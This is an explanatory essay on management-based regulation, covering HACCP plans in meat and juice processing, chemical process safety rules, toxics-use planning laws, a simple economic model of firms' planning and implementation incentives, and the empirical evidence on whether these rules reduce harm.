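# Management-based regulation and how far it depends on firms' own commitment

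## What is management-based regulation, and where does a firm's commitment enter?

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study the hazards of its own operations, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow that plan. The government specifies the topics the plan must cover, and the firm supplies most of the content. Rules of this kind apply to American meat and seafood processors, chemical plants, manufacturers that use large amounts of toxic substances and, since 2025, developers of the most capable AI models.

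The name and the usual definition come from Coglianese and Lazer (2003). *Management-Based Regulation* classifies rules by the stage at which government intervenes in a firm's work. Any organisation plans, acts and then produces outputs, which include pollution, injuries and food poisoning as well as the goods it sells. Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage and prescribes the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage, setting a result and leaving the means to the firm. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to carry out analysis and make internal rules aimed at a public goal. The resulting plan must typically identify hazards, choose measures against them, provide for monitoring and training, and include a way to check whether it works.

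US rules on roast beef include an example of each approach. Before January 1999, technology-based rules from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the Department of Agriculture's meat inspection branch, required plants to meet prescribed cooking times and temperatures, according to a later FSIS directive to its inspectors. FSIS's *Performance Standards for the Production of Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1999) converted these requirements into performance standards, which let each plant design its own process as long as it made the product safe. For cooked beef, that meant a required reduction in Salmonella. FSIS's *Compliance Guidelines For Meeting Lethality Performance Standards* (1999) gave optional advice on meeting the standards. The same plant must also have a risk plan under a management-based system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Regulators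 often combine approaches like this, so a plant's good record may be partly due to each of them.

The idea predates the term "management-based regulation". In 1982, John Braithwaite wrote about "enforced self-regulation", and Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan wrote about "mandated self-regulation". Coglianese and Lazer treat both as labels for much the same idea. "Meta-regulation", a term associated with the Australian legal scholar Christine Parker, is broader and means overseeing how firms regulate themselves instead of directly controlling what they do.

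### When regulators choose it

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation is strongest when a performance standard is impractical because the government cannot cheaply measure the result it cares about, and no single technology would suit all firms because they differ too much or change too quickly.

Food meets both conditions. Inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which misses microbes. Laboratory tests can find microbes, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. Contamination also varies within a single lot, so one clean sample is weak evidence about the rest. Plants differ too. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates most foods other than meat, observed that even among fruit juice processors, no two have the same supplies, technique or facilities.

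The output is harder still to measure for chemical accidents, because disasters are rare. A regulator who judged plants by their accidents would learn almost nothing about most of them until it was too late. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent such events, and in 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted its process safety management (PSM) standard. A firm that holds more than a specified quantity of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures for normal operation and for emergencies, and audit its own compliance every three years. By Coglianese and Lazer's figures, the standard covered more than 25,000 facilities, in industries from petroleum to public wastewater treatment.

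In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) similarly argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules.

These conditions are only a guide. Coglianese and Lazer allow that good management may beat the available technology even in a uniform industry. Their case also rests on the assumption that a firm can generally work out how to reduce a harm more cheaply than the government can. That is plausible for a large chemical company but less obvious for a sausage maker with half a dozen staff. FSIS's *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021), which the agency wrote for small and very small plants, suggests that plants lacking the expertise turn to consultants, trade associations or university extension offices.

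Management-based rules also differ widely in how much they leave to the firm. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, as *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes it, a firm must study its use of toxic chemicals, write a plan for reducing it and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but it need not carry the plan out. HACCP and PSM also require firms to carry out their plans. The level of detail varies too. Massachusetts requires a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxics, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists subjects that operating procedures must address, including initial startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. Some regulators approve plans before firms use them, as Canada did for fish processors when Coglianese and Lazer wrote; American regulators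 reviewed fish processors' plans afterwards, during inspections. Coglianese and Lazer see a tension in deciding how specific to be, because vague criteria are hard to enforce consistently, while very detailed ones remove the flexibility that was the reason for choosing this kind of rule.

### How a meat plant's plan works

A roast beef plant, for example, receives raw meat, then seasons, cooks, chills, packs and ships it. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the plant's duties under *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996).

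The plant first draws a flow chart of every step, and FSIS recommends walking through the building to check the chart. For each step, the plant's team then asks what could make the food unsafe. The hazard might be biological (Salmonella on the raw meat), chemical (soy, an allergen, in a seasoning) or physical (a metal fragment from a machine). The analysis must include hazards that occur before the meat arrives and after it leaves.

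The team then judges which of these hazards are "reasonably likely to occur". A hazard meets this legal test if a prudent establishment would control it, either because it has occurred before or because there is a reasonable possibility that it will occur without controls. If a hazard meets the test, the plant must have a critical control point at that step or a later one, meaning a place in the process where it can prevent the hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. If not, the team writes down why. The reason is often that a routine programme, such as cleaning or temperature control, already prevents the hazard.

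For roast beef, cooking and chilling are natural control points. Each needs a critical limit, the value at which control counts as lost. Clostridia, bacteria whose spores can survive cooking, multiply fastest in meat between 130°F and 80°F (about 54°C to 27°C), so FSIS's *Appendix B Compliance Guidelines* advise that during chilling the inside of the meat spend no more than 1.5 hours in that range and no more than 5 hours between 80°F and 40°F. A plant may adopt those numbers as its critical limits. It may also use others if they come from scientific documents or other reliable sources, as FSIS's *HACCP Model for Full Cooked-Not Shelf Stable Roast Beef* puts it, and if the plant designs them to meet any applicable performance standard.

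The plan must then specify how and how often the plant will monitor each limit. It must also specify what the plant will do when the meat misses a limit, and who is responsible for doing it. The plant has to find and remove the cause, bring the control point back under control, prevent a recurrence and keep any unsafe product off the market. If a problem arises that the plan does not cover, the plant must hold the affected meat, decide whether it is fit to sell, and have a trained person consider whether the plan needs changing.

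An employee records the actual temperature or time when the event happens, with the date, the hour and a signature or initials. Before the meat ships, the plant reviews the records for that batch, and where practicable the reviewer is someone who did not write them. The plant must also test the whole plan at the start, calibrate its instruments, and reassess the plan every year and after any change that could affect it, such as a new supplier or a higher production volume.

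Finally, the most senior person on site, or someone higher in the company, signs the plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the signature means that the plant accepts the plan and will implement it. A plant that fails to do so risks having its meat classed as adulterated, which would make it illegal to sell. FSIS staff may read the plan and the records, watch a measurement or take their own samples, but the plant does not need their approval to start work under the plan.

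### Four meanings of commitment

FSIS draws a plant's food safety system as a pyramid, with the HACCP plan at the top, sanitation and operating procedures in the middle, and "Management Commitment to Food Safety" at the base. In this setting, "commitment" tends to cover four separate things, and a rule can influence some of them far more easily than others.

- Motivation is the willingness of managers and staff to spend money, time and output on the plan's purpose beyond what enforcement compels. This is commitment in the strict sense.
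- Competence is knowing what the hazards are and how to control them. The Code of Federal Regulations deals with this directly: only someone who has completed a course in HACCP may develop or modify a plan, although that person may be an outsider.
- Governance means the arrangements that decide who can approve, change, check or override the plan. Coglianese and Nash observe that environmental regulators long treated the firm as a "black box", when its effect on the environment depends partly on matters such as reporting lines, which professionals attend key meetings and what employees earn rewards or penalties for.
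- Workplace culture is what people on the floor take to be normal. FSIS suggests that a plant find out by asking what an employee would do if a check at a control point failed, and whether that employee would feel able to speak up.

A firm can have one of these without the others. The owner of a small plant may care a great deal about customers' health but not know that slow chilling is dangerous. A large company may employ excellent microbiologists but have them report to a manager whose bonus depends on how much the plant produces.

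### Where each one enters

The list of hazards depends first on competence, since a team cannot list a hazard it has never heard of. Motivation also matters, because each hazard the team judges likely requires a control point, and each control point means more measuring, recording and discarding of product. In an FSIS example, a plant that makes cooked chicken nuggets concludes that Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, is not reasonably likely to occur because the plant tests for it and follows well-designed sanitation procedures. That conclusion can be sound, and the plant has to keep evidence to support it. But a plant whose managers want fewer control points can record the same conclusion on thinner evidence.

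Coglianese and Lazer argue that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, particularly if the remedy is expensive. The firm's specialised knowledge makes it the right author of the plan but also allows it to leave such a hazard out. Their argument is based on incentives, and they don't estimate how often firms do this.

The rule controls the strictness of limits more closely, because a plant must be able to cite scientific support and must meet the performance standards. The plant still has choices, since the FSIS chilling guidelines offer more than one schedule and describe the 1.5-hour version as preferable. A plant might choose that version and aim for 75 minutes to leave a margin, or it might look for the slowest schedule it can defend. The choice can depend on who has authority over the limits. A quality manager who must approve them can insist on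 another chiller, but whoever controls the budget may overrule a manager who only advises.

Commitment also matters during a busy shift. Suppose that on the evening before a holiday, a batch of beef takes an hour and fifty minutes to cool to 80°F, when the limit is an hour and a half, and a truck is waiting at the loading dock. The plan requires the plant to hold the beef until it has established that the meat is safe. But the employee taking the temperature could record a false time, and no inspector can watch every reading. Whether the employee records the true time will depend largely on the plant's culture, particularly on what happened to the last person who reported a bad result. If the employee does, someone must have the authority to stop the shipment and expect the owner to support that decision even though it loses a sale. Someone must also know and care enough to ask why the chiller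 was slow, or the problem will recur.

The main question about management-based regulation is how much of the result is due to the rule when the firm writes the plan. Suppose the plant's beef is consistently safe. The law may have forced the owner to do an analysis he would otherwise have skipped. Or he may have run the plant this way for years, since, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, a company known for making its customers ill does not stay in business for long. The Salmonella standard and the inspectors may also have contributed. The HACCP rule addresses competence through its training requirement, and governance through the signature and the second review of the records. It cannot make an owner care about safety, but penalties can give him a financial reason to act as if he did.

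Researchers can compare firms before and after a rule takes effect, which measures the overall change, or compare well-run and badly run firms under the same rule, which measures how much results vary between them. If illness falls after a new rule, managers' motives may still matter, because the whole improvement might have come from the plants that took the rule seriously. The rule may also have helped even where good and bad plants differ widely, since the bad ones might have been worse without it.

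## When will a firm plan and act without being made to?

A roast beef plant with a careful owner might write a risk plan and hold back meat that cools too slowly even if no law required it, while another plant might do neither. Coglianese and Lazer offer a simple economic model of this difference, in which a firm decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. The model shows when requiring firms to plan is enough by itself, and how requiring them to carry out their plans can discourage them from studying their hazards at all.

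### The firm's two decisions

The model has five quantities, all measured in money from the firm's point of view:

- Cp is the cost of planning, which the firm knows at the start.
- M is the firm's net payoff from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only by planning.
- E(M) is what the firm expects, before it plans, that payoff to be.
- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
- P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then not carrying out the plan.

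An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches one offender in ten and fines it $100,000, the expected penalty is $10,000.

By the time a firm decides whether to carry out its plan, it has already spent Cp, so that cost no longer affects its choice. It gets M if it acts and loses P2 if it doesn't, so it acts when M is greater than −P2. Without a penalty, the firm adopts only measures that pay for themselves. With an expected penalty of $50,000, it will also accept a measure that leaves it up to $50,000 worse off.

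A firm plans when the expected payoff, E(M), minus the cost of planning, Cp, is greater than −P1, where P1 is the penalty for not planning. If there is no penalty, the expected payoff must exceed the cost of planning.

When no law obliges the firm to act, E(M) is an average over everything the firm might find, with money-losing measures counted as zero because the firm can ignore them. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing profitable. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

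### Which duties are needed

Coglianese and Lazer get four cases by asking whether planning pays for itself and whether carrying out the plan does.

| Duty needed | Is planning worthwhile for the firm? | Is acting worthwhile for the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes: E(M) − Cp > 0 | Yes: M > 0 |
| Planning only | No: E(M) − Cp < 0 | Yes: M > 0 |
| Implementation only | Yes: E(M) − Cp > 0 | No: M < 0 |
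| Both | No: E(M) − Cp < 0 | No: M < 0 |

Where no duty is needed, a government can just publish advice. The European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, for example, sets out guidelines for managing environmental effects. Many firms have adopted them voluntarily, partly because pollution often means wasted material. Coglianese and Lazer add that some firms may join such a scheme only for the publicity, since nobody makes them follow through.

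A duty to plan is enough when a firm would profit from acting on what it found but doesn't expect to find enough to justify the search. Suppose planning in the example costs $120,000. The firm expects to gain only $100,000, so it won't plan unless it faces an expected penalty of more than $20,000 or receives a subsidy of that size, perhaps as free training. Firms that then found the $1 million saving would take it without further pressure. The Massachusetts toxics law relies on this reasoning. But such a firm still loses $20,000 on average by planning, so the duty makes sense only if the public gains at least that much.

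An implementation duty matters when a firm plans in the hope of saving money but finds something that would help the public at the firm's expense. For example, a manufacturer looking for waste might discover a cleaner process that costs more than it saves. The firm already knows about the process, so the regulator's task is to get the firm to use it.

Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably one where firms must be required both to plan and to act. They give food as an example. Investigators often cannot trace contaminated food to a particular plant, so the plant bears only part of the cost of the illness it causes. It therefore has too little reason to look for hazards or to pay for controls when it finds them. The argument is plausible, but Coglianese and Lazer don't count how many industries fit it.

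Another reason for a legislature to impose both duties is that M is unknown until a firm has planned, so nobody can sort firms into the four cases beforehand. Two identical plants might make the same study, but one might find a saving and need no legal duty, while the other might find an expensive hazard and need an implementation duty.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

A duty to implement the plan also affects whether the firm will plan at all. Coglianese and Lazer extend their example by adding a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected saving is still $100,000, but the firm now also faces an expected loss of $200,000, so E(M) falls from $100,000 to −$100,000. The firm would refuse to plan even if planning were free, and would therefore miss the $1 million saving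 it might have found.

To see the effect of the two penalties more easily, suppose planning costs $40,000. Coglianese and Lazer don't give a figure for this example.

| P1 | P2 | Value of planning to the firm | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $60,000 | Plans, but acts only if it finds the saving |
| $0 | $500,000 | $10,000 | Plans, but would rather risk the penalty than spend $2 million |
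| $0 | Over $2 million | −$140,000 | Does not plan |
| $150,000 | Over $2 million | −$140,000 | Plans, and carries out whatever it finds |

No value of P2 will work alone, because the firm stops planning once P2 passes $600,000 but won't pay for the $2 million measure until P2 passes $2 million. The regulator must also set P1 above $140,000, so that refusing to plan costs the firm more than planning.

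Even then, the firm could plan but leave the expensive discovery out of the document. If nobody notices, the firm avoids both penalties and planning is worth $60,000 again. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to implement the plan must come with at least enough planning rules for outsiders to see how the firm reached it. They suggest penalties for falsifying data, protection for whistleblowers and independent measurement of some of the data. The regulator also needs staff who can judge whether the plan fits the data.

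Investigating can be risky for a firm even if it has no duty to implement its plans, because it may make existing violations easier to detect. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2000) gives the example of the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado, which discovered through a costly review of its own operations that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors reported the emissions, which the state would never have known about without the review, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines.

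In Pfaff and Sanchirico's own model, ordinary fines lead to too little investigation. They assume that a firm must investigate a problem before it can fix it, and that investigating makes the regulator more likely to find out. Suppose a leak does $1 million of harm, and the regulator has a 50% chance of learning about it if the firm has investigated and a 10% chance if it hasn't. A $2 million fine gives a firm that knows about the leak the right incentive, because the expected fine of $1 million equals the harm. The firm will make the repair if it costs, say, $600,000. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $200,000 in fines, so it does better to leave the leak undiscovered and unrepaired, even if investigating costs nothing.

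The firm also has to consider that it might find a problem too expensive to fix. If the repair cost $1.5 million, a firm that found the leak would not repair it, and investigating would have raised its expected fine from $200,000 to $1 million.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for firms that did not investigate. In this example it would be $10 million, because a 10% chance of paying that amount makes the expected fine equal to the harm. But a regulator usually cannot see how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on indirect signs, such as whether the firm disclosed or corrected the violation. A planning duty partly helps because the regulator can ask to see the plan, but a firm can write a plan that looks complete without investigating much.

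American policies on voluntary environmental audits provide some evidence on whether firms behave this way. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to reduce fines for violations that firms found, disclosed and corrected themselves. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that firms disclosed with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the violations firms disclosed and 17.0% of those the agency found. Of 600 violations in an EPA newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

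Firms would produce this pattern if they looked mainly for problems that were cheap to fix, or didn't disclose the expensive ones. But the disclosed violations would look minor even if firms had investigated everything, because the policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused or might cause serious harm.

Guerrero and Innes (2008) provide a better test in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* because they measured pollution. They compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003, as states adopted different laws to encourage audits. Some laws gave audits "privilege", which generally stops a regulator from using an audit report as evidence against the firm. Others gave complete immunity from penalties for violations that firms reported themselves. Privilege lowered emissions by about 8% to 16%, depending on the statistical model,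 while complete immunity raised them by about 5% to 12%. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), also found that privilege tended to reduce pollution.

The results fit the theory well. Privilege makes it safer for a firm to audit itself but leaves penalties for pollution in place, whereas immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent pollution. Guerrero and Innes attribute the fall in emissions to more auditing, but they did not observe the audits themselves. States also chose which laws to adopt, and although the study controls for lasting differences between states and industries, other changes at the same time could have affected the results. Because the audits were voluntary, the study is only indirect evidence about compulsory plans.

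### How regulators can respond, and at what cost

P1 and P2 depend on the regulator's ability to recognise a poor plan or a neglected one. Coglianese and Lazer discuss several ways to make the regulator more likely to do so.

One option is to make the planning duty more specific, which makes it easier to enforce but leaves firms less flexibility. Vague terms also let an inspector who has grown too close to a firm interpret them in its favour. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sought a compromise in its HACCP rules for seafood by adding detailed optional guidance to a more general binding rule. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as compulsory, which would remove much of the flexibility.

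Prior approval lets a regulator reject a poor plan before the firm uses it. It is most useful when rules cannot define a good plan in advance, or when firms have strong reasons to hide what they know. It can also reduce Cp, because officials who have seen many plans can advise a firm that is writing its first. But approval adds to the regulator's work, because officials must still inspect the firm later. In 2002, officials in the two largest US meat inspection offices, which did not require prior approval, estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the HACCP plans in their areas. At that pace, a plant that needed approval for each change would face a long wait or have to keep using an outdated plan. Reviewing plans during ordinary inspections takes less work, but a firm may use a bad plan for years before an official reads it.

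Records let an inspector check what happened on days when nobody from the government was present. But the firm writes them, and an honest record of a failure can become evidence against it. How often inspectors need to visit therefore depends on what they are checking. An occasional visit is enough for a refrigeration unit, which will still be there next year, but work surfaces may be clean only while the inspector is in the building. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, government inspectors were continuously present in meat plants, whereas the FDA visited fish processors about once a year. Cost was part of the reason, since meat plants are much larger and a permanent inspector there covers more production.

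A regulator can also let private auditors do some of the checking. They may know an industry better than a government inspector does, and they save public money. If audits are voluntary, a firm's refusal to have one may be a reason to inspect it early. However, the firm normally chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator has to check the auditors too. Coglianese and Nash describe a proposal to use insurers instead, because an insurer that misses a hazard may have to pay for the accident.

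All of these measures also impose costs on firms that would have planned well anyway, because a regulator cannot see M directly and so cannot easily exempt them.

### Do firms really decide this way?

The model treats a firm as one person who knows the odds and chooses whatever pays best, so it leaves out disagreement inside the firm. It also assumes that planning always reveals M, however little the planners know about the hazards.

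Commitment can enter the model only as a higher M. Suppose an owner would give up $2.5 million to avoid making customers ill. If the necessary equipment costs $2 million, his M is $500,000, and he will buy the equipment even without a penalty. An owner who cares only about profit and would gain nothing from the equipment has an M of −$2 million. The model doesn't explain why the two owners differ. Unless someone can measure commitment separately, the only evidence that the first owner had a high M is that he bought the equipment. The model also takes M as given, so it cannot show whether an inspection would make an owner care more about safety or just resent the inspector.

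This gap affects what a regulator can expect from a planning duty. At a Harvard workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise, researchers and practitioners discussed, without settling, whether environmental management systems improve results or whether committed managers would have done as well without them. If managers' attitudes matter most, a duty to plan may produce little more than a document. But some well-meaning managers may be unable to make progress without a formal system, in which case the duty would help because they are committed.

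Coglianese and Lazer mention an alternative in a footnote, drawn from the behavioural theory of the firm that Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963. In this theory, managers have limited attention and tend to "satisfice", meaning that they stop searching once they have an acceptable solution. A firm may then fail to plan because its managers were busy with other things and never compared E(M) with Cp. A planning duty could work by putting the subject on their agenda. Coglianese makes a similar point in *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* about rare disasters, which firms may fail to analyse because they seem so unlikely.

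Higher penalties should have different effects under the two views. If firms calculate, they respond to the expected penalty, so doubling the fine should have the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it, at least for a firm that is indifferent to risk. Firms should respond as soon as they learn about the change and concentrate on whatever the regulator can punish. Raising P2 alone may reduce planning, as in the example above. If attention is the main constraint, a higher fine that managers never think about will do very little. An actual inspection or penalty should have more effect, because it interrupts their routine. The effect may spread to hazards that the inspector did not mention, and it should fade as managers turn to other problems.

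Studies of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) give some support to the attention view. Scholz and Gray (1990), in *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries*, analysed inspections and injuries at 6,842 American manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985. They found that the probability of a penalty and its size affected injuries differently. This is not decisive, because a calculating firm that dislikes or enjoys risk would also respond differently to the two. They also found that the effects of enforcement took time to appear, and that injury rates tended to correct themselves over a few years, as one might expect if a bad year draws managers' attention to safety. An earlier version, *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, estimated that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%.

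Mendeloff and Gray (2005) tested the idea more directly in *Inside the black box*. If firms only correct the violations that inspectors cite, only the related types of injury should fall. Citations did reduce those injuries, but inspections also affected a wider range, which suggests that managers began paying more attention to safety in general. A calculating firm has less reason to do this, since most OSHA citations are for breaches of specific standards. But Mendeloff and Gray point out that an inspection may also remind managers of their legal and moral obligations, which is another possible explanation.

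These studies cover OSHA enforcement in general, not management-based rules. If their findings carry over, a planning duty could be useful even with modest penalties, provided the firm's managers take part in the planning. A plant that hands all the planning to a consultant could meet the duty without its managers giving safety any more thought.

Attention is also more likely to lead to cheap improvements than to expensive ones. A manager who notices a hazard that would cost $2 million to fix still has to decide whether to spend the money. Many participants at the Harvard workshop thought the largest environmental gains required major investment or a change in business strategy, and they doubted that management-based measures could lead firms to make such changes without stricter technology-based or performance-based rules.

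## Do these rules reduce harm on average?

Some of these rules appear to reduce harm on average. American state laws that require factories to plan for using fewer toxic chemicals seem to have reduced pollution, and a federal HACCP rule for fruit juice seems to have prevented several hundred illnesses a year. In both cases, researchers compared what the rule covered with something it did not cover. The early figures for meat, seafood and chemical accidents are weaker evidence because they come only from comparing the years before and after a rule.

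### Toxic chemicals

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act is a useful test of planning by itself because it requires firms to make plans but not to carry them out. Firms report on their planning to the state, but as Coglianese and Lazer note, the plans themselves stay confidential, so neighbours and environmental groups cannot use them to pressure a firm.

Suppose a factory cleans metal parts in an open tank of solvent. The law would require it to work out how much solvent it buys, how much evaporates and how much leaves as waste, and then to consider options such as a lid for the tank or a water-based cleaner. The factory will probably buy the lid if it would pay for itself within a year, but it doesn't have to switch to the water-based cleaner if that would cost more than the solvent.

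Massachusetts has credited the law with at least part of a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in their toxic emissions. Emissions fell by more than the national average. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law, so some of the decline in Massachusetts may have had regional causes, such as a shift towards cleaner industries.

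A before-and-after comparison can also credit a programme with changes that happened before it began. Coglianese and Nash give an example from Jason Scott Johnston's study of the Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary scheme that the EPA and the metal finishing industry set up in 1998. Some 300 firms joined and could show that they had reduced their environmental impact since 1992, but Johnston found that many of the improvements had happened before the programme existed.

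Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a better comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so she could compare plants that had to plan with plants that didn't. Her data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database in which plants report the toxic chemicals they release.

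Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases by more pounds than other plants did. Coglianese and Nash, describing an earlier presentation of this research, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants elsewhere. Plants under the laws were also more likely to take up source reduction, which means creating less toxic waste instead of treating it afterwards.

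The estimate compares the change in releases at plants in the planning states with the change at similar plants elsewhere. For example, if plants in the planning states had cut their releases by 100,000 pounds and the others by 40,000, the estimated effect of the laws would be a cut of 60,000 pounds. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new federal rule. The laws were also compulsory, so the result cannot come from keen managers signing up firms that would have cut pollution anyway, as it might in a voluntary programme.

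But the fourteen states were not a random sample. A state whose voters care about pollution may be more likely both to pass a planning law and to inspect its factories often, and those factories may already have been improving faster than others.

All these figures also depend on what plants report. Bennear explains in a later presentation that, for most chemicals, a plant has to report only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. A plant that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,500 can therefore stop reporting. Its releases then fall to zero in the data, although it may still be releasing nearly as much as before.

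Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, reported that this problem might account for up to 40% of the observed decline in releases in Massachusetts. If that share applied to the full 87% fall the state announced, the true fall would be about 52%. They also found that sorting plants into four groups by reported releases might put a plant in the wrong group 45% of the time, a serious difficulty for anyone using such data to pick out well-run firms. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, later analyzed the thresholds, also using Massachusetts data.

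Federal thresholds are the same in every state, so some of this error should cancel out when researchers compare states. It won't cancel out completely if planning laws make plants more likely to drop just below a threshold. Planning laws might have this effect because a plant that uses slightly less of a chemical may escape the planning duty as well as the reporting duty.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, reduced the problem by following nearly 6,500 plants that had to report in every year from 1988 to 2003. They counted only chemicals whose reporting rules stayed the same throughout. They found that state pollution prevention programmes lowered an average plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%. That figure is an average over the years a programme was running, so a small lasting reduction could produce the same result as a large brief one.

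The programmes that Bui and Kapon studied offered technical advice, education, grants and awards, and imposed filing fees and penalties for failing to report, but they differed from planning laws. A state that required plans might also have offered free advice, so it is hard to say how much of the effect Bennear found came from the planning requirement and how much from the advice. But Bui and Kapon also found that the programmes' benefits spread to plants in other states, mainly through contacts within an industry. If knowledge from planning spread in the same way, Bennear's comparison plants would have improved too, and her study would understate the effect of the laws.

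Pounds are also only a rough measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others. A plant that replaced a large amount of a mild solvent with a small amount of a more toxic one would appear to have improved. Plants also don't have to report chemicals they use in amounts below a threshold. According to Bennear's presentation, the threshold for lead fell to 100 pounds only in 2001, so before then a plant could use several thousand pounds of lead a year without reporting it.

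### Food

HACCP rules require firms to write a plan and carry it out, so their results cannot show what planning achieves by itself. There was also little evidence in advance of how well they would work. According to *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, the Department of Agriculture said in 1995 that it did not know enough to predict how effective its HACCP rule for meat and poultry would be.

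The first results looked good. HACCP began in American seafood and meat plants in 1997 and 1998. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Department of Agriculture then found Salmonella less often in poultry, beef, pork and turkey, with reductions of about 10% to 60% depending on the product. The combined incidence of illness from the seven foodborne bacteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The FDA did not track bacteria in seafood in the same way, but it found that sanitary practices had improved.

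Coglianese and Lazer warn that none of these figures control for other causes. The Salmonella results are especially hard to interpret because the Department of Agriculture introduced performance standards for Salmonella along with HACCP, and a plant that expected to fail the tests had a reason to buy better equipment even without HACCP.

The illness figures are an even less direct measure of the rule's effect. People catch these bacteria from many foods that the meat and seafood rules did not cover, and from mistakes in restaurants and home kitchens. Illness also fell while reviewers were still finding serious gaps in most of the HACCP plans they examined. The imperfect plans may still have prevented some illness, or something else may have caused the decline.

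The evidence for juice is stronger. Large processors had to comply with the FDA's juice rule by January 2002, smaller ones by January 2003 and very small ones by January 2004, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering. As with meat, juice counts as adulterated if the processor fails to carry out its plan, according to NC State Extension's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)*.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used CDC records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in the same way as the pollution example. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice, and that its benefits compared well with its costs. The data begin about four years before the first deadline and continue for almost five years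 after the last one, so the estimate reflects more than any initial burst of effort.

The method assumes that without the rule, illnesses from juice would have followed the same trend as the illnesses used for comparison. That assumption might be wrong if juice makers were already changing their methods because of earlier outbreaks. Outbreaks are also irregular, so when the total effect is a few hundred illnesses a year, one or two large outbreaks before the rule could noticeably change the estimate.

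A different objection comes from the Mercatus Center's author, who attended an FDA meeting about the rule and argues that only apple and orange juice were causing problems and that the solution was pasteurisation, not HACCP. The FDA could have required pasteurisation directly, which would have been technology-based regulation. But a processor that analyses its hazards may well choose pasteurisation as its control, so the rule could have worked by leading more firms to pasteurise. Minor and Parrett's result supports the claim that the rule as a whole reduced illness, but it doesn't show whether a simple order to pasteurise would have done as well.

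In 2015 the FDA extended similar duties to many other foods through its preventive-controls rule. The Regulatory Review's *Stopping Contaminated Food Hazards Before They Arise* (2015) reports that the foods the rule covers cause about 903,000 illnesses a year, at a cost of $2.2 billion. The FDA calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented 157,000 of these illnesses, or about 17%, but did not predict how many it would prevent.

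That number is a break-even point, and the juice study is weak evidence of whether the rule will reach it. Juice makers could use a well-understood treatment that kills the most important bacteria. Many other foods have no single step that does this, so their makers depend more on a series of smaller precautions, such as cleaning, separating raw ingredients from finished products and keeping food cold.

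### Chemical accidents

OSHA's PSM standard is meant to protect workers from chemical accidents, and the EPA's 1996 Risk Management Program is meant to protect the surrounding public. The EPA's rule covers more than 15,000 facilities. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the two rules have improved safety practices, and industry and unions have supported them.

Better practices should reduce accidents, but the early figures do not show that the rules did so. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA adopted its standard only in 1992, halfway through that period, and the EPA's rule came near the end. Some firms may have acted early because OSHA had announced its plans in 1990. Others may have been responding to the Bhopal disaster of 1984, or to insurers and lawsuits.

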